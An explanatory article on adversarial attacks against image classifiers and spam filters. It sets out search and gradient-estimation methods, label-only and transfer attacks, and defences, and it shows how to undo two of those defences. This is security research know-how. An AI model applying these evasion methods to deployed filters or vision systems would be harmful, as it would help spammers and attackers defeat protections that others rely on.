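# Adversarial machine learning as search: how one model is used to find inputs that make another produce a chosen output

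## What is being searched for, and how the search loop works

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of it is a search for inputs that make a model do a particular wrong thing. The model might label images, filter email or steer a vehicle. There are far too many possible inputs to try by hand, so a second program proposes an input and uses the model's response to choose the next one. This program can be a few lines of code that make random changes, or it can be a learned model. Attackers can use it to make a model fail, and the engineers who built the model can use it to find failures before deployment.

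### Classifiers and controllers

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It receives each input as a list of numbers; for a grey photograph, these are the brightness values of the pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A picture of a cat might score 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", so its label is "cat". When there are only two classes, one number is enough. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a Bayesian spam filter that computes the probability that a message is spam, from 0 for certainly legitimate to 1 for certainly spam.

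A training algorithm, not a programmer, produces the rule that turns pixels into class scores. It adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs agree with the known labels of a large collection of examples. The resulting rule usually works well on new inputs that resemble the examples, but training guarantees nothing about the output for any particular new input, even one very close to an example.

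A controller repeatedly takes in an observation of its surroundings, such as the positions of nearby aircraft, and returns an action, such as an instruction to climb. Each action changes the surroundings and so affects the next observation. Engineers write some controllers by hand and train others with reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes reinforcement learning as an agent interacting with an environment and learning the policy that maximises its reward. A controller can fail through a series of actions that each looked harmless, so a search against one has to choose a sequence of disturbances, one per time step. The same logic applies to a search against a classifier, which is a simpler example.

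### The search problem

The target is the model or system under attack; papers also call it the victim, the defender or the system under test. The searcher is the procedure or model that proposes inputs to the target; papers also call it the attacker or the red-teamer. A query is one input sent to the target, together with the response. The allowed set contains the inputs that the searcher may use. The score is a number that falls as an input gets closer to producing the chosen output, so the searcher tries to minimize it. It differs from the class scores, which the target outputs, though the searcher usually computes it from them.

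Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, and f(x) for the list of class scores that the target returns. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state the task as a minimisation under a constraint:

minimise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x′ is the altered input and L is the loss, the formula that produces the score. The bars denote the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Two common measures of size are the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) and the straight-line distance across all pixels (the ℓ2 norm). Every pixel must also stay between 0 and 1 so that x′ is still an image.

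Without the bound, the task would be trivial, because the searcher could swap the cat for a photograph of a dog and the new label would be right. Keeping x′ close to x is a stand-in for keeping the true answer the same, and it works fairly well for photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, start from the premise that an imperceptible change does not normally alter what an image shows. Closeness works less well for other kinds of input. A malicious program must still work after the change, and Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that an attacker can manage this by inserting instructions that never execute, which has little to do with distance between pixels. Whoever sets up the search must therefore decide which inputs to allow, and any result holds only for that set.

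For the loss, Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin, which is the class score of the true class minus the best class score among the others:

L(f(x′), y) = f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′)

For the cat above, the margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Suppose an altered picture gets 0.48 for "cat" and 0.42 for "dog". The label is still "cat", but the margin has dropped to 0.06, so the change brought the search closer to success. The search succeeds once the margin falls below zero, because another class then scores higher than the true one. A search that uses only labels cannot distinguish the two pictures, so it needs some other form of guidance.

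That goal is untargeted because any wrong label satisfies it. In a targeted search, the label must be a particular wrong class t, chosen beforehand. The searcher instead minimizes the highest score among the other classes minus f_t(x′). The targeted task is at least as hard, because any picture classified as t also satisfies the untargeted goal.

Papers on adversarial attacks use "targeted" in two senses. Biggio and Roli use it for attacks on a given set of samples, for instance to harm one user of a service, as opposed to attacks on any sample. Other papers, including most of those on images, use it for attacks that aim for a particular class. Biggio and Roli call these attacks error-specific, and call attacks error-generic when any wrong class will do. They warn that the two senses of "targeted" are easy to confuse.

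A search can also fix the label and let the distance vary. Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change r to an input x that makes the network label x + r as l. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for label l, adjusting the weight until the network assigns label l. This estimates how much distance the change of label takes, whereas a search with ε fixed tests whether the label can change within that distance.

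### The loop

The simplest way to attack the minimisation is random search, which runs as follows.

1. The searcher makes a random change to the best input it has so far. If the result falls outside the allowed set, it trims the values back until they fit.
2. It sends the new input to the target and receives the class scores.
3. It computes the score of the new input, for instance the margin.
4. If the score is lower than the best so far, the new input replaces the old one. Otherwise the searcher discards it.
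5. It stops when the target gives the output it was looking for, or when it has used up its queries. If neither has happened, it returns to the first step.

The search only requires comparing two numbers, so it works without knowledge of how the target works inside. Running the target takes nearly all of the computing time, so papers report how many queries an attack uses. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that variants of random search differ mainly in how they draw the random change.

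A target with four inputs is small enough to follow by hand. It multiplies the inputs by the weights w = (1, −2, 3, −1) and adds the results to get a sum, written w·x. The label is negative if the sum is below 0 and positive otherwise. Every input starts at 0.5, so the sum is 0.5 − 1.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the label is positive. The searcher can move each input up or down by 0.1, and its goal is to make the label negative. The sum can serve as the score. The searcher begins by raising all four inputs, then proposes reversing one change at a time.

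| Query | Changes to the four inputs | Score | What the searcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.6 | takes this as its starting point |
| 2 | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.0 | keeps it |
| 3 | +0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.4 | discards it |
| 4 | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.2 | stops, because the label is now negative |

The starting point was worse than the original input, and one of the three proposals was a mistake, but the search still finished in four queries. This was a fairly lucky run, because a searcher that picks the change to reverse at random each time needs six proposals on average after the first query. A searcher with access to the weights would not need to search. It would lower the inputs with positive weights and raise the ones with negative weights.

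### Why guessing is not enough

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish random search from random guessing in a footnote. A guesser draws each input independently from the allowed set, without using the results of earlier attempts. In the example, there are 16 ways to choose the four signs, and only the pattern in the last row of the table brings the sum below 0, so independent guessing takes 16 queries on average. If the guesser draws each change from anywhere between −0.1 and +0.1, instead of choosing only between those two values, the share of successful inputs falls to 1 in 144.

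The difference is small with four inputs. With twenty inputs, and again only one sign pattern that works, guessing takes about a million queries on average. Reversing one sign at a time and keeping the improvements takes about 72, even if every sign starts out wrong. The gap is much larger for an image, which has thousands of inputs.

Those figures somewhat overstate how well the loop works, because the target in the example is linear. Each input value contributes to the sum independently of the others, so a reversal that improves the score remains an improvement whatever else changes. In a neural network the input values interact, and a searcher that accepts only improvements can get stuck at an input from which no small change helps, even though better inputs exist elsewhere in the allowed set. Searches that follow the slope of the score instead of taking random steps have the same problem.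 *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest, within a bound on the distance from the original sample. The paper describes this local procedure as particularly susceptible to failure. One reason is that the classifier's score does not reflect how common an input is in the data, so the descent can reach regions where a low score is a poor indicator of success.

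Szegedy and colleagues tested random noise on three small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. The networks got 2.0 to 2.1% of unaltered test images wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rates only to between 2.2 and 2.6%. Optimised changes of about the same size made each network misclassify every image. The optimisation used the networks' gradients, so the comparison doesn't measure how quickly a random search would succeed. It does show that the harmful directions are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that a searcher needs some kind of feedback to find them.

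### Poisoning and copying

The search described so far is what the NIST taxonomy calls an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a model that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker corrupts the model itself by inserting or modifying training examples or by tampering with the parameters. Some attacks combine the two. In a backdoor attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

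Model extraction resembles the search loop because it can also consist of sending many queries and recording the answers. However, the attacker wants information about the model, such as its architecture or parameters, rather than an input that fools it. An attacker can combine the two by building an imitation of the target, searching for inputs that fool the imitation, and then trying them on the original. Biggio and Roli call such an imitation a surrogate classifier.

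### Origins

The search loop is older than adversarial machine learning. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit random search to Rastrigin, who introduced it in 1963 as a general optimisation method. In his version, each random step had the same length and could point in any direction.

In December 2002 Paul Graham, whose work had made Bayesian spam filters popular, argued that spammers could not beat the filters by diluting their messages with innocent words, because the words that count as innocent differ from one recipient to the next and spammers can't know them. John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam-filter project, tested this and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words without any feedback got only 0.04% of the messages through the filter.

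He then got feedback by putting random words and a web bug in each message. A web bug is a remote image that shows the sender whether the message got through. When a message did, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, the second filter had found a small set of words that could get a spam past the first. As Graham-Cumming (2004) explains in *spam classification breaker*, the method relied on the target filter being naive, meaning that it counted a word typical of legitimate mail in a message's favour wherever the word appeared. He adds in the same post that the 10,000 messages were not strictly necessary. Around 40% of the uncommon words he found on the web near his own email address counted as purely legitimate to his filter, although this method was less effective than the one with feedback. These results weaken Graham's assumption that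 spammers could not know a recipient's words.

According to Graham-Cumming, the proposals stayed random throughout, and the attack accumulated what it learned in the second filter's word statistics, whereas random search would have stored it as the best message so far. He called the method impractical. It is also easy to block, because a mail program that does not load remote images sends no response for the second filter to learn from. He called the attack "poisoning", but in NIST's terms an attack that alters incoming messages to get them delivered is evasion.

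Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning to the same year, citing other work on spam by Dalvi and colleagues and then by Lowd and Meek. These researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message could defeat linear classifiers and leave the message readable. Biggio and Roli stress the date because many later papers start the history in 2014, when the results of Szegedy and colleagues on deep networks (neural networks with many layers) had become widely known. Szegedy and colleagues reported in December 2013 that, for every network and sample they tried, they could find a change that was hard to see and made the network wrong. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every original correctly and every altered version "ostrich".

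Szegedy and colleagues thought of these inputs as small pockets of low probability that are hard to find efficiently by random sampling around an image, so they used gradients. They were right about sampling, but the Square Attack later found such inputs from the class scores alone, using a random search that keeps each change that improves the result.

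## What each query reveals, and how many are needed

Some searchers can see the target's gradients or class scores. Others see only the label it returns, and some can't send any queries before the real attempt. A searcher who gets less information from each query generally needs more queries.

### Full access to the model

With white-box access, the searcher can read the target's parameters and compute the gradient of the score. The gradient is a list with one number per input value, which tells how fast the score rises as that value rises. For the four-input target in the worked example, it is simply the list of weights: 1, −2, 3 and −1. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, moves every input value by the same amount against the sign of its gradient:

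x′ = x − α · sign(∇L(x))

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the score at x, and α is the step size. With α = 0.1, one step gives the pattern that random search took four queries to find.

In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can fail to produce the chosen output. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps instead (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, *Random Logit Scaling*, 2026). After each step, it moves the input back into the allowed set if necessary and recomputes the gradient. One backward pass computes the whole gradient and takes about as long as a few ordinary queries, however many values the input has.

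The developers of a model have this access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with public parameters or steals a private one. Developers testing their own system have no reason to do without the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) calls white-box attacks unrealistic because they need full access to the target, which is a fair objection for a model behind a web service but not for a published one.

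### Class scores

A customer has score-based access when a web service returns a confidence score for each class. Queries to such a service usually cost money, so Krone and colleagues count queries as carefully as successes.

The searcher can still estimate the gradient by finite differences. It queries the target twice, once with one input value raised slightly and once with that value lowered slightly, then divides the difference between the results by the distance between the two inputs. This method, called central differences, takes two queries per input value, so the four-input target needs eight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries. At 100 queries per second, that takes about 50 minutes, and an attack like PGD needs a new gradient after every step.

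ZOO, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2017, used differences of this kind on a few pixels at a time, so it could start changing the image before it had measured the other pixels. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) credit ZOO with outperforming the earlier attacks that relied on a substitute model, and with prompting much of the later research.

A cheaper method changes all the input values at once, in a random direction u, and measures how the score changes along it. Averaging over n such directions gives

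(1/(2nσ)) Σ [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] u

where σ is a small step size and the entries of u are independent draws from a normal distribution. This takes 2n queries, and the searcher chooses n. In the worked example, the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) raises the score at a rate of 1, so it contributes (1, 1, 1, 1) to the sum. That is a poor likeness of the true gradient, (1, −2, 3, −1), but over many random directions the errors cancel. An attack by Ilyas and colleagues (2018) uses an estimator of this kind, under the name natural evolution strategies (NES). Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a one-sided version, which compares each L(x + μu) with L(x), where μ is again a small step. It needs only n + 1 queries, but curvature in the score biases it more.

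A gradient estimated from few queries is inaccurate. If the target is linear near the image and the searcher uses 50 random directions, or 100 queries, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.018, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 100,000 queries. But a poor estimate is often enough, because the searcher can take a step after 100 queries, and the random errors of successive steps partly cancel.

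Dashtbani and colleagues ran NES against an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Any wrong label counted as a success, and each pixel value could change by up to 0.05. NES succeeded on 99.3% of the images, and its successful attacks took 1,406 queries on average. That is less than half a percent of what central differences need for one gradient. The Bandits attack of 2019 also exploits the similarity of gradients from one step to the next and between neighbouring pixels. It needed 428 queries on average and succeeded on 99.6% of the images.

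Krone and colleagues get more out of each query by having the searcher do more computation. Their attack, RIBA, starts with five random perturbations and trains a very small network, the critic, to predict how well a perturbation will work. A second set of parameters, the generator, holds a mean and a spread for every pixel value and produces the next perturbation. Between queries, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the generator 120 times. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, RIBA needed a median of 50 queries, compared with 67 for the Square Attack. On ImageNet, RIBA's median was lower than the Square Attack's against a vision transformer but higher against an older convolutional network.

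An attack's efficiency also depends on whether queries are counted individually or in batches. RIBA needed 107 queries on average when it sent them one at a time. When it sent eight at once, it needed only 24 batches, but those contained 192 queries. Batching is therefore better if the service limits the number of calls, but it costs more if the service charges per image.

An attacker who sees only class scores can do nearly as well as one with full access to the model. Krone and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model that had undergone adversarial training, meaning its training data included altered inputs. RIBA fooled the model on 18% of the images, the same share as PGD with real gradients, while the fast gradient sign method fooled it on 13%. The test used only 100 images, so it could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

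### Labels only

A spam filter gives the sender one bit of information per message, namely whether it was delivered, and Graham-Cumming's web bug collected just that bit. Many deployed systems reveal no more than that. Far from the boundary between two classes, small changes leave the label unchanged, so the searcher learns nothing from them. Label-only attacks therefore start with an input that already gets the wanted label but is too different from the original, and bring it closer to the original.

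The basic tool is bisection. The searcher draws a straight line from the original to the wrongly labelled input and queries the midpoint. The label shows which half contains the boundary, and the searcher repeats the process on that half. In the worked example, the original is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), labelled positive, and the wrongly labelled input is (1, 1, 0, 1), labelled negative. Queries at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the way return negative, negative and positive, so the boundary lies between an eighth and a quarter of the way, and its exact position is one fifth. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1024 of the segment.

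The point where the line crosses the boundary may still be much farther from the original than other points on the boundary. The Boundary Attack, published by Brendel and colleagues in 2018, moves along the boundary to look for a closer one. It takes a random step sideways and a small step towards the original, and keeps the new point if the label is still wrong. This is a random search that uses distance as the score and the label to decide whether a point is admissible.

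HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), uses the labels to estimate a gradient. It starts from a point on the boundary and queries the target at small random offsets from it. It multiplies each offset by +1 if the target returns the wanted label and by −1 if it doesn't, then averages the results. This reverses the offsets that lead out of the wanted region, so the average points away from the boundary and into that region. The searcher steps in that direction, then bisects back towards the original input to find a boundary point closer to it.

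On a target that is approximately linear near the input, labels alone can be used to estimate the gradient's direction about as efficiently as class scores. For an image with 150,528 input values, 100 labels give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.021 to the true direction, compared with 0.018 for 100 queries using central differences of the scores. Labels do slightly better because each one tests a new direction, whereas a central difference uses two queries per direction. But the label method works only at the decision boundary, so the searcher has to use more queries to find the boundary again after every step. The search also starts from an input that may look nothing like the original.

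RayS, from 2020, does not use gradients. It considers only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount r, and uses bisection to find the smallest r that changes the label. Then it reverses the signs for a block of pixels and keeps the reversal if a smaller r now changes the label. In the worked example, the direction (+, +, −, +) changes the label at r = 0.1, and reversing the first sign reduces this to 0.071.

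All of these methods are harder to use when the goal is a particular wrong class, because the searcher first has to find that class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the searcher a picture that the target already assigns to the chosen class. It makes a variant of this picture by rotating or cropping it, changing its colours or adding noise. The signs of the differences between the variant's pixel values and the original's give the search direction. GuidedRay queries one point along this direction and drops the direction if the label there is not the chosen class. If it is, GuidedRay bisects to find the boundary and continues with the block reversals of RayS.

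Yuan and colleagues compared six label-only attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, with a randomly chosen target class for each image. Five of the attacks use a picture of the target class, and all five received the same one. The sixth, RayS, does not use one. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), and by up to 0.2 on ImageNet. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

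| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | CIFAR-100, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Tangent | 9.1% | 51.0% | 15.5% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 26.1% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
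| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 30.4% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet figures allow changes of up to 0.2, a fifth of the whole brightness range, which a person would easily see. When any wrong label counted as success, GuidedRay fooled the same ImageNet network on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries and on 93.9% within 5,000, with changes of at most 0.03. RayS did about as well. So most of the difficulty comes from having to produce a chosen class, and rather little from seeing only the network's labels.

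Finding a direction that leads to the target class seems to be the main obstacle. In a separate test on ImageNet with up to 10,000 queries, RayS never found one. GuidedRay found one for 42.0% of the images, close to its overall success rate of 40.2%, which suggests that most attacks that find a direction go on to succeed. Increasing the number of pictures of the target class to 30 raised GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

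Two of the paper's results are hard to reconcile. The one-query test accepted 47.2% of the directions that Yuan and colleagues took directly from ImageNet pictures, but when they scanned 200 points along such directions, only 10.1% reached the chosen class at any point. The scan should find at least about as many successful directions as the test. Part of the gap may be explained by the scan trimming pixel values to the valid range, which the formula for the one-query test does not do.

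Adversarial training protected models much more than restricting attackers to labels did. On two CIFAR-10 models trained with variants of adversarial training, GuidedRay reached a success rate of 5.7% after 5,000 queries, and no other attack tested exceeded 1.3%.

### No queries before the attempt

A searcher that can't query the target beforehand can still use a transfer attack, which sends the target an input that fooled a surrogate (or substitute) classifier. This suits someone who gets only one try. The searcher needs a suitable public model or some data to train a substitute. The target's owner has nothing to notice until the searcher sends the input.

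Attacks built on a substitute model can work on the target because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar rules. Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013 that an altered image made for one network often fooled another trained on different examples. The similarity does not need to be close. For example, a linear target might have 150,528 inputs with weights of equal magnitude, and a substitute might have the right sign for 60% of them. A change built from the substitute's signs pushes 60% of the inputs the right way and 40% the wrong way, so it has 20% of the effect of a white-box step. This is almost 80 times the effect of a random pattern of signs, which typically achieves about 0.26%.

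The same arithmetic explains why almost nothing transfers when the two models agree on little more than half of the signs, as can happen when they had different training data or rely on different features. An attack can also fit its substitute too closely and exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. Some methods counter this by using several substitutes at once, because a change that fools all of them should rely less on the quirks of any one. Aiming for a particular class is harder still, because both models have to put the altered image in that class rather than in just any wrong one.

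When an input built on a substitute model fails to fool the target, queries to the target can help correct it, and several attacks combine the two methods. Krone and colleagues mention LeBA and the Simulator attack, which keep adjusting the substitute to match the target's outputs. Other attacks take search directions from the substitute's gradient and test them on the target. Yuan and colleagues left attacks of this kind out of their comparison because such attacks need an extra model. Their figures therefore apply to attackers without a substitute and may overstate how many queries an attacker with one needs.

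### Detecting and blurring the queries

A service can also store recent queries, compare new ones with them and block accounts that send long runs of near-duplicates. Gradient estimation requires many images that differ only slightly, and few ordinary customers send those. Fu and colleagues note that such detection limits how many queries a searcher can make, which favors efficient methods. Detection does not stop transfer attacks. A searcher that knows about it can also spread queries over many accounts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

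The service can also add random noise to each input before classifying it. Two nearly identical queries then return different class scores even if the searcher's change had no effect, which makes small improvements hard to detect. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The stronger of two noise levels lowered the success rate of NES from 99.5% to 88.4% and raised the average number of queries from 347 to 927. It also lowered the model's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, because noise sometimes changes the label the model gives an honest customer's image.

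Noise averages out, so sending the same input ten times and averaging the responses reduces it by a factor of about three. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed the Square Attack 1,000 steps against the weaker noise level. It succeeded on 56.8% of images with one query per step and on 82.7% with ten queries per step.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues propose a different kind of randomness that doesn't change the predicted label. A classifier first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into class scores that add up to 1. Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by one random positive number m, drawn anew for every query. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy doesn't change. But the gap between the class scores varies with m, so when a searcher compares the margins from two queries, the difference comes mostly from m.

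The tests used 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and allowed changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value and up to 10,000 queries. Any wrong label counted as success. On ImageNet, with m between 0.5 and 10, the Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 59.6%, and that of NES from 99.3% to 57.8%. With m up to 1,000, the Square Attack's success rate fell to 48.5%. The attacks that still succeeded took only 14 queries on average, so they probably depended more on a good starting pattern than on information from the class scores.

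Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images against a searcher that knows of it and averages over repeated queries. Using ten queries per step instead of one raised the searcher's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% for the narrow range of m, and from 36.3% to 42.5% for the wide one. The defence works much better than adding noise to the inputs.

Averaging is a weak response to this defence, however. All the logits in one response share the same m, so m cancels out of any ratio between them. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and m is 3, the service returns 6, 3 and 0. The gap between the first two is half the gap between the first and the last in both cases. A searcher could therefore remove the randomness that m adds, with no extra queries, by dividing the margin by the overall spread of the logits. This works directly in the paper's threat model, where the service returns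 the scaled logits themselves. If the service returns class scores instead, the gaps between their logarithms have the same ratios, as long as rounding has not turned the scores into ones and zeros. How well a search would do with this ratio as its score is an open question.

### Dashed Line Defense

Other defences give every input a fixed but misleading response. One from 2022, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), makes the reported margin rise over part of the range when the true margin falls. Two groups broke it in 2026 with nearly the same idea. When the search stops making progress, the searcher starts accepting higher reported margins instead of lower ones, and switches back when that stalls too. Dashtbani and colleagues used this method to raise the success rate of the Square Attack against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%, although the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

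Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead a search in both directions. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length 6, measured in logits. If the true margin lies a distance d above the bottom of its interval, the service reports a value either 1.8 + 0.7d or 1.8 − 0.3d above the bottom, alternating between the two formulas in narrow bands. Suppose a searcher trying to lower the margin has an input with a true margin of 1.5, which the service reports as 2.85. The searcher finds an input with a true margin of 1.4, reported as 1.38, and keeps it. It then gets stuck, because true margins of 1.3 and 1.2 are reported as 2.71 and 1.44, which both look worse than 1.38.

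Fu and colleagues tested the Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that three networks classified correctly, allowing 2,500 queries and changes of up to 0.05. Besides the standard search, they tried three adaptive ones. The first reverses direction when it stalls, the second accepts a worse input with a fixed probability, and the third, simulated annealing, accepts a worse input with a probability that shrinks over time. The table shows the accuracy of one of the networks, a WideResNet-50, under attack, so higher is better for the defender.

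| Search | No defence | Noise on inputs | AAA, sine version | AAA, linear version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Fixed probability | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues compare the worst result in each column, and Dashed Line Defense does best, with 60.9% accuracy. But that figure comes from annealing, which leaves 58.1% accuracy even without a defence, so it is little evidence of how well the defence works. The paper also proves that a standard search has an exponentially small chance of success under certain assumptions, including small steps and a starting margin of at least one full interval. Those assumptions can't hold for every image, because the standard search still fooled the defended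 network on more than a quarter of them.

The protection also depends on keeping two fixed numbers secret. A searcher that knows these settings can tell which of the two formulas produced a reported margin, although Fu and colleagues argue that it can't. The formula with the plus sign only gives values at least 1.8 above the bottom of the interval, and the one with the minus sign only gives values at most 1.8 above it. A report of 2.85 must come from the first, so the true margin is (2.85 − 1.8)/0.7 = 1.5. A report of 1.38 must come from the second, so the true margin is (1.8 − 1.38)/0.3 = 1.4. None of these searches uses this flaw. Recovering the margin this way takes no additional queries and returns the searcher to the "no defence" column, where the standard search left an accuracy of 1.6%.

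### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues also give deterministic responses, but calculate them from the target's own gradient. For every query, their Gradient Confusion Defense looks for a set of class scores that keeps the label, stays fairly close to the true scores, and makes the gradient a searcher would infer point as far as possible from the real one. This adds about 15% to the running time. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the class scores added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2. That exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the scores after the optimisation.

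The tests allowed only 1,000 queries, a tenth of the number Dashtbani and colleagues allowed. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 47.3% under Random Logit Scaling in the same test. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, it fell from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA lowered it further, to 26.7%.

Javeri and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the defence misleads a random search. For small steps, the chance that a comparison comes out wrong is at least the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180 degrees. They measured mean angles of about 25 to 28 degrees along attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, which guarantees an error in only about one comparison in seven. At such angles, a small step along the apparent gradient still lowers the true score, so the search should slow down but keep going. Instead, it seems to have stalled,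 since the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 took an average of 11 queries out of the 1,000 allowed. A test with a larger query budget would show whether the search stalls or only slows down.

The adaptive tests do not settle the matter. Javeri and colleagues ran two of them on ImageNet with the vision transformer. Averaging over ten responses succeeded on 24.0% of the images, and the reversing search succeeded on 30.1%. The ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% under a limit of 0.05 per pixel value, so if the adaptive tests used the same limit, both did worse than it did. This isn't surprising, because a deterministic defence gives the same response every time a query is repeated, so averaging adds no information, and the reversing search was built to beat AAA. An attack designed against gradient confusion itself would be a better test.

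### Searching without the scores

Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all leave the predicted label unchanged. A searcher can therefore ignore the class scores and use a label-only attack. Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both acknowledge that their defences offer no protection against such attacks.

Label-only attacks need more queries than attacks that use class scores, but the results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that the difference is manageable when any wrong label will do. Using labels alone and changes of at most 0.03, RayS fooled an undefended ImageNet network on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries and on 93.4% within 5,000. Against the Random Logit Scaling defence, the score-based Square Attack had success rates between 48.5% and 59.6% on ImageNet, with up to 10,000 queries and changes of up to 0.05. The comparison is rough because the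 networks differ, but the label-only attack did better with fewer queries and smaller changes. At best, such defences make the class scores useless to an attacker, and a service can achieve that more simply by not returning them.

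## Random search with small perturbations

The Square Attack simply recolours random squares of an image and keeps the changes that help, yet it was the standard attack in the tests of defences. It often needs only a few dozen queries against an undefended network. An image has so many input values that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the class scores, and the search can succeed even when nearly half of those changes are wrong.

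### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, make the argument with a linear target, like the four-input one but with d inputs. If the searcher changes the inputs by a list of amounts δ, the weighted sum changes by w·δ. When no input value may move by more than ε, the largest possible change comes from moving every value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. It equals

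ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

In the four-input example, this is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 0.7, and subtracting it takes the sum from 0.5 to −0.2. A target with more inputs has more terms in the brackets, while ε stays the same. With enough inputs, changes smaller than the rounding error of an ordinary digital image can change the result.

Random signs do far worse, because most of their effects cancel. The typical size (the standard deviation) of the change is then

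ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

If all the weights have the same size, the aligned change is √d times the typical random one. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the ratio is about 388. Unequal weights lower the ratio, which is 1.8 instead of 2 in the four-input example.

Suppose the label of such an image flips once the sum has moved by 2% of the largest possible change. A single random pattern of signs would have to move the sum nearly eight standard deviations from its average, which has a chance of about one in 200 trillion. Yet a successful pattern needs only 51% of its signs to be right. A search that starts from a random pattern, with about half the signs right, and tries reversing one sign at a time needs about 1,500 useful reversals. Half of the reversals it tries help, so it needs about 3,000 queries.

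Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on random noise barely protected it from attack, because noise rarely points in a harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method fooled one of their networks for recognizing handwritten digits on 89.4% of the altered images. Training the same kind of network on such images cut the error rate to 17.9%, but training it on random noise left the rate at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

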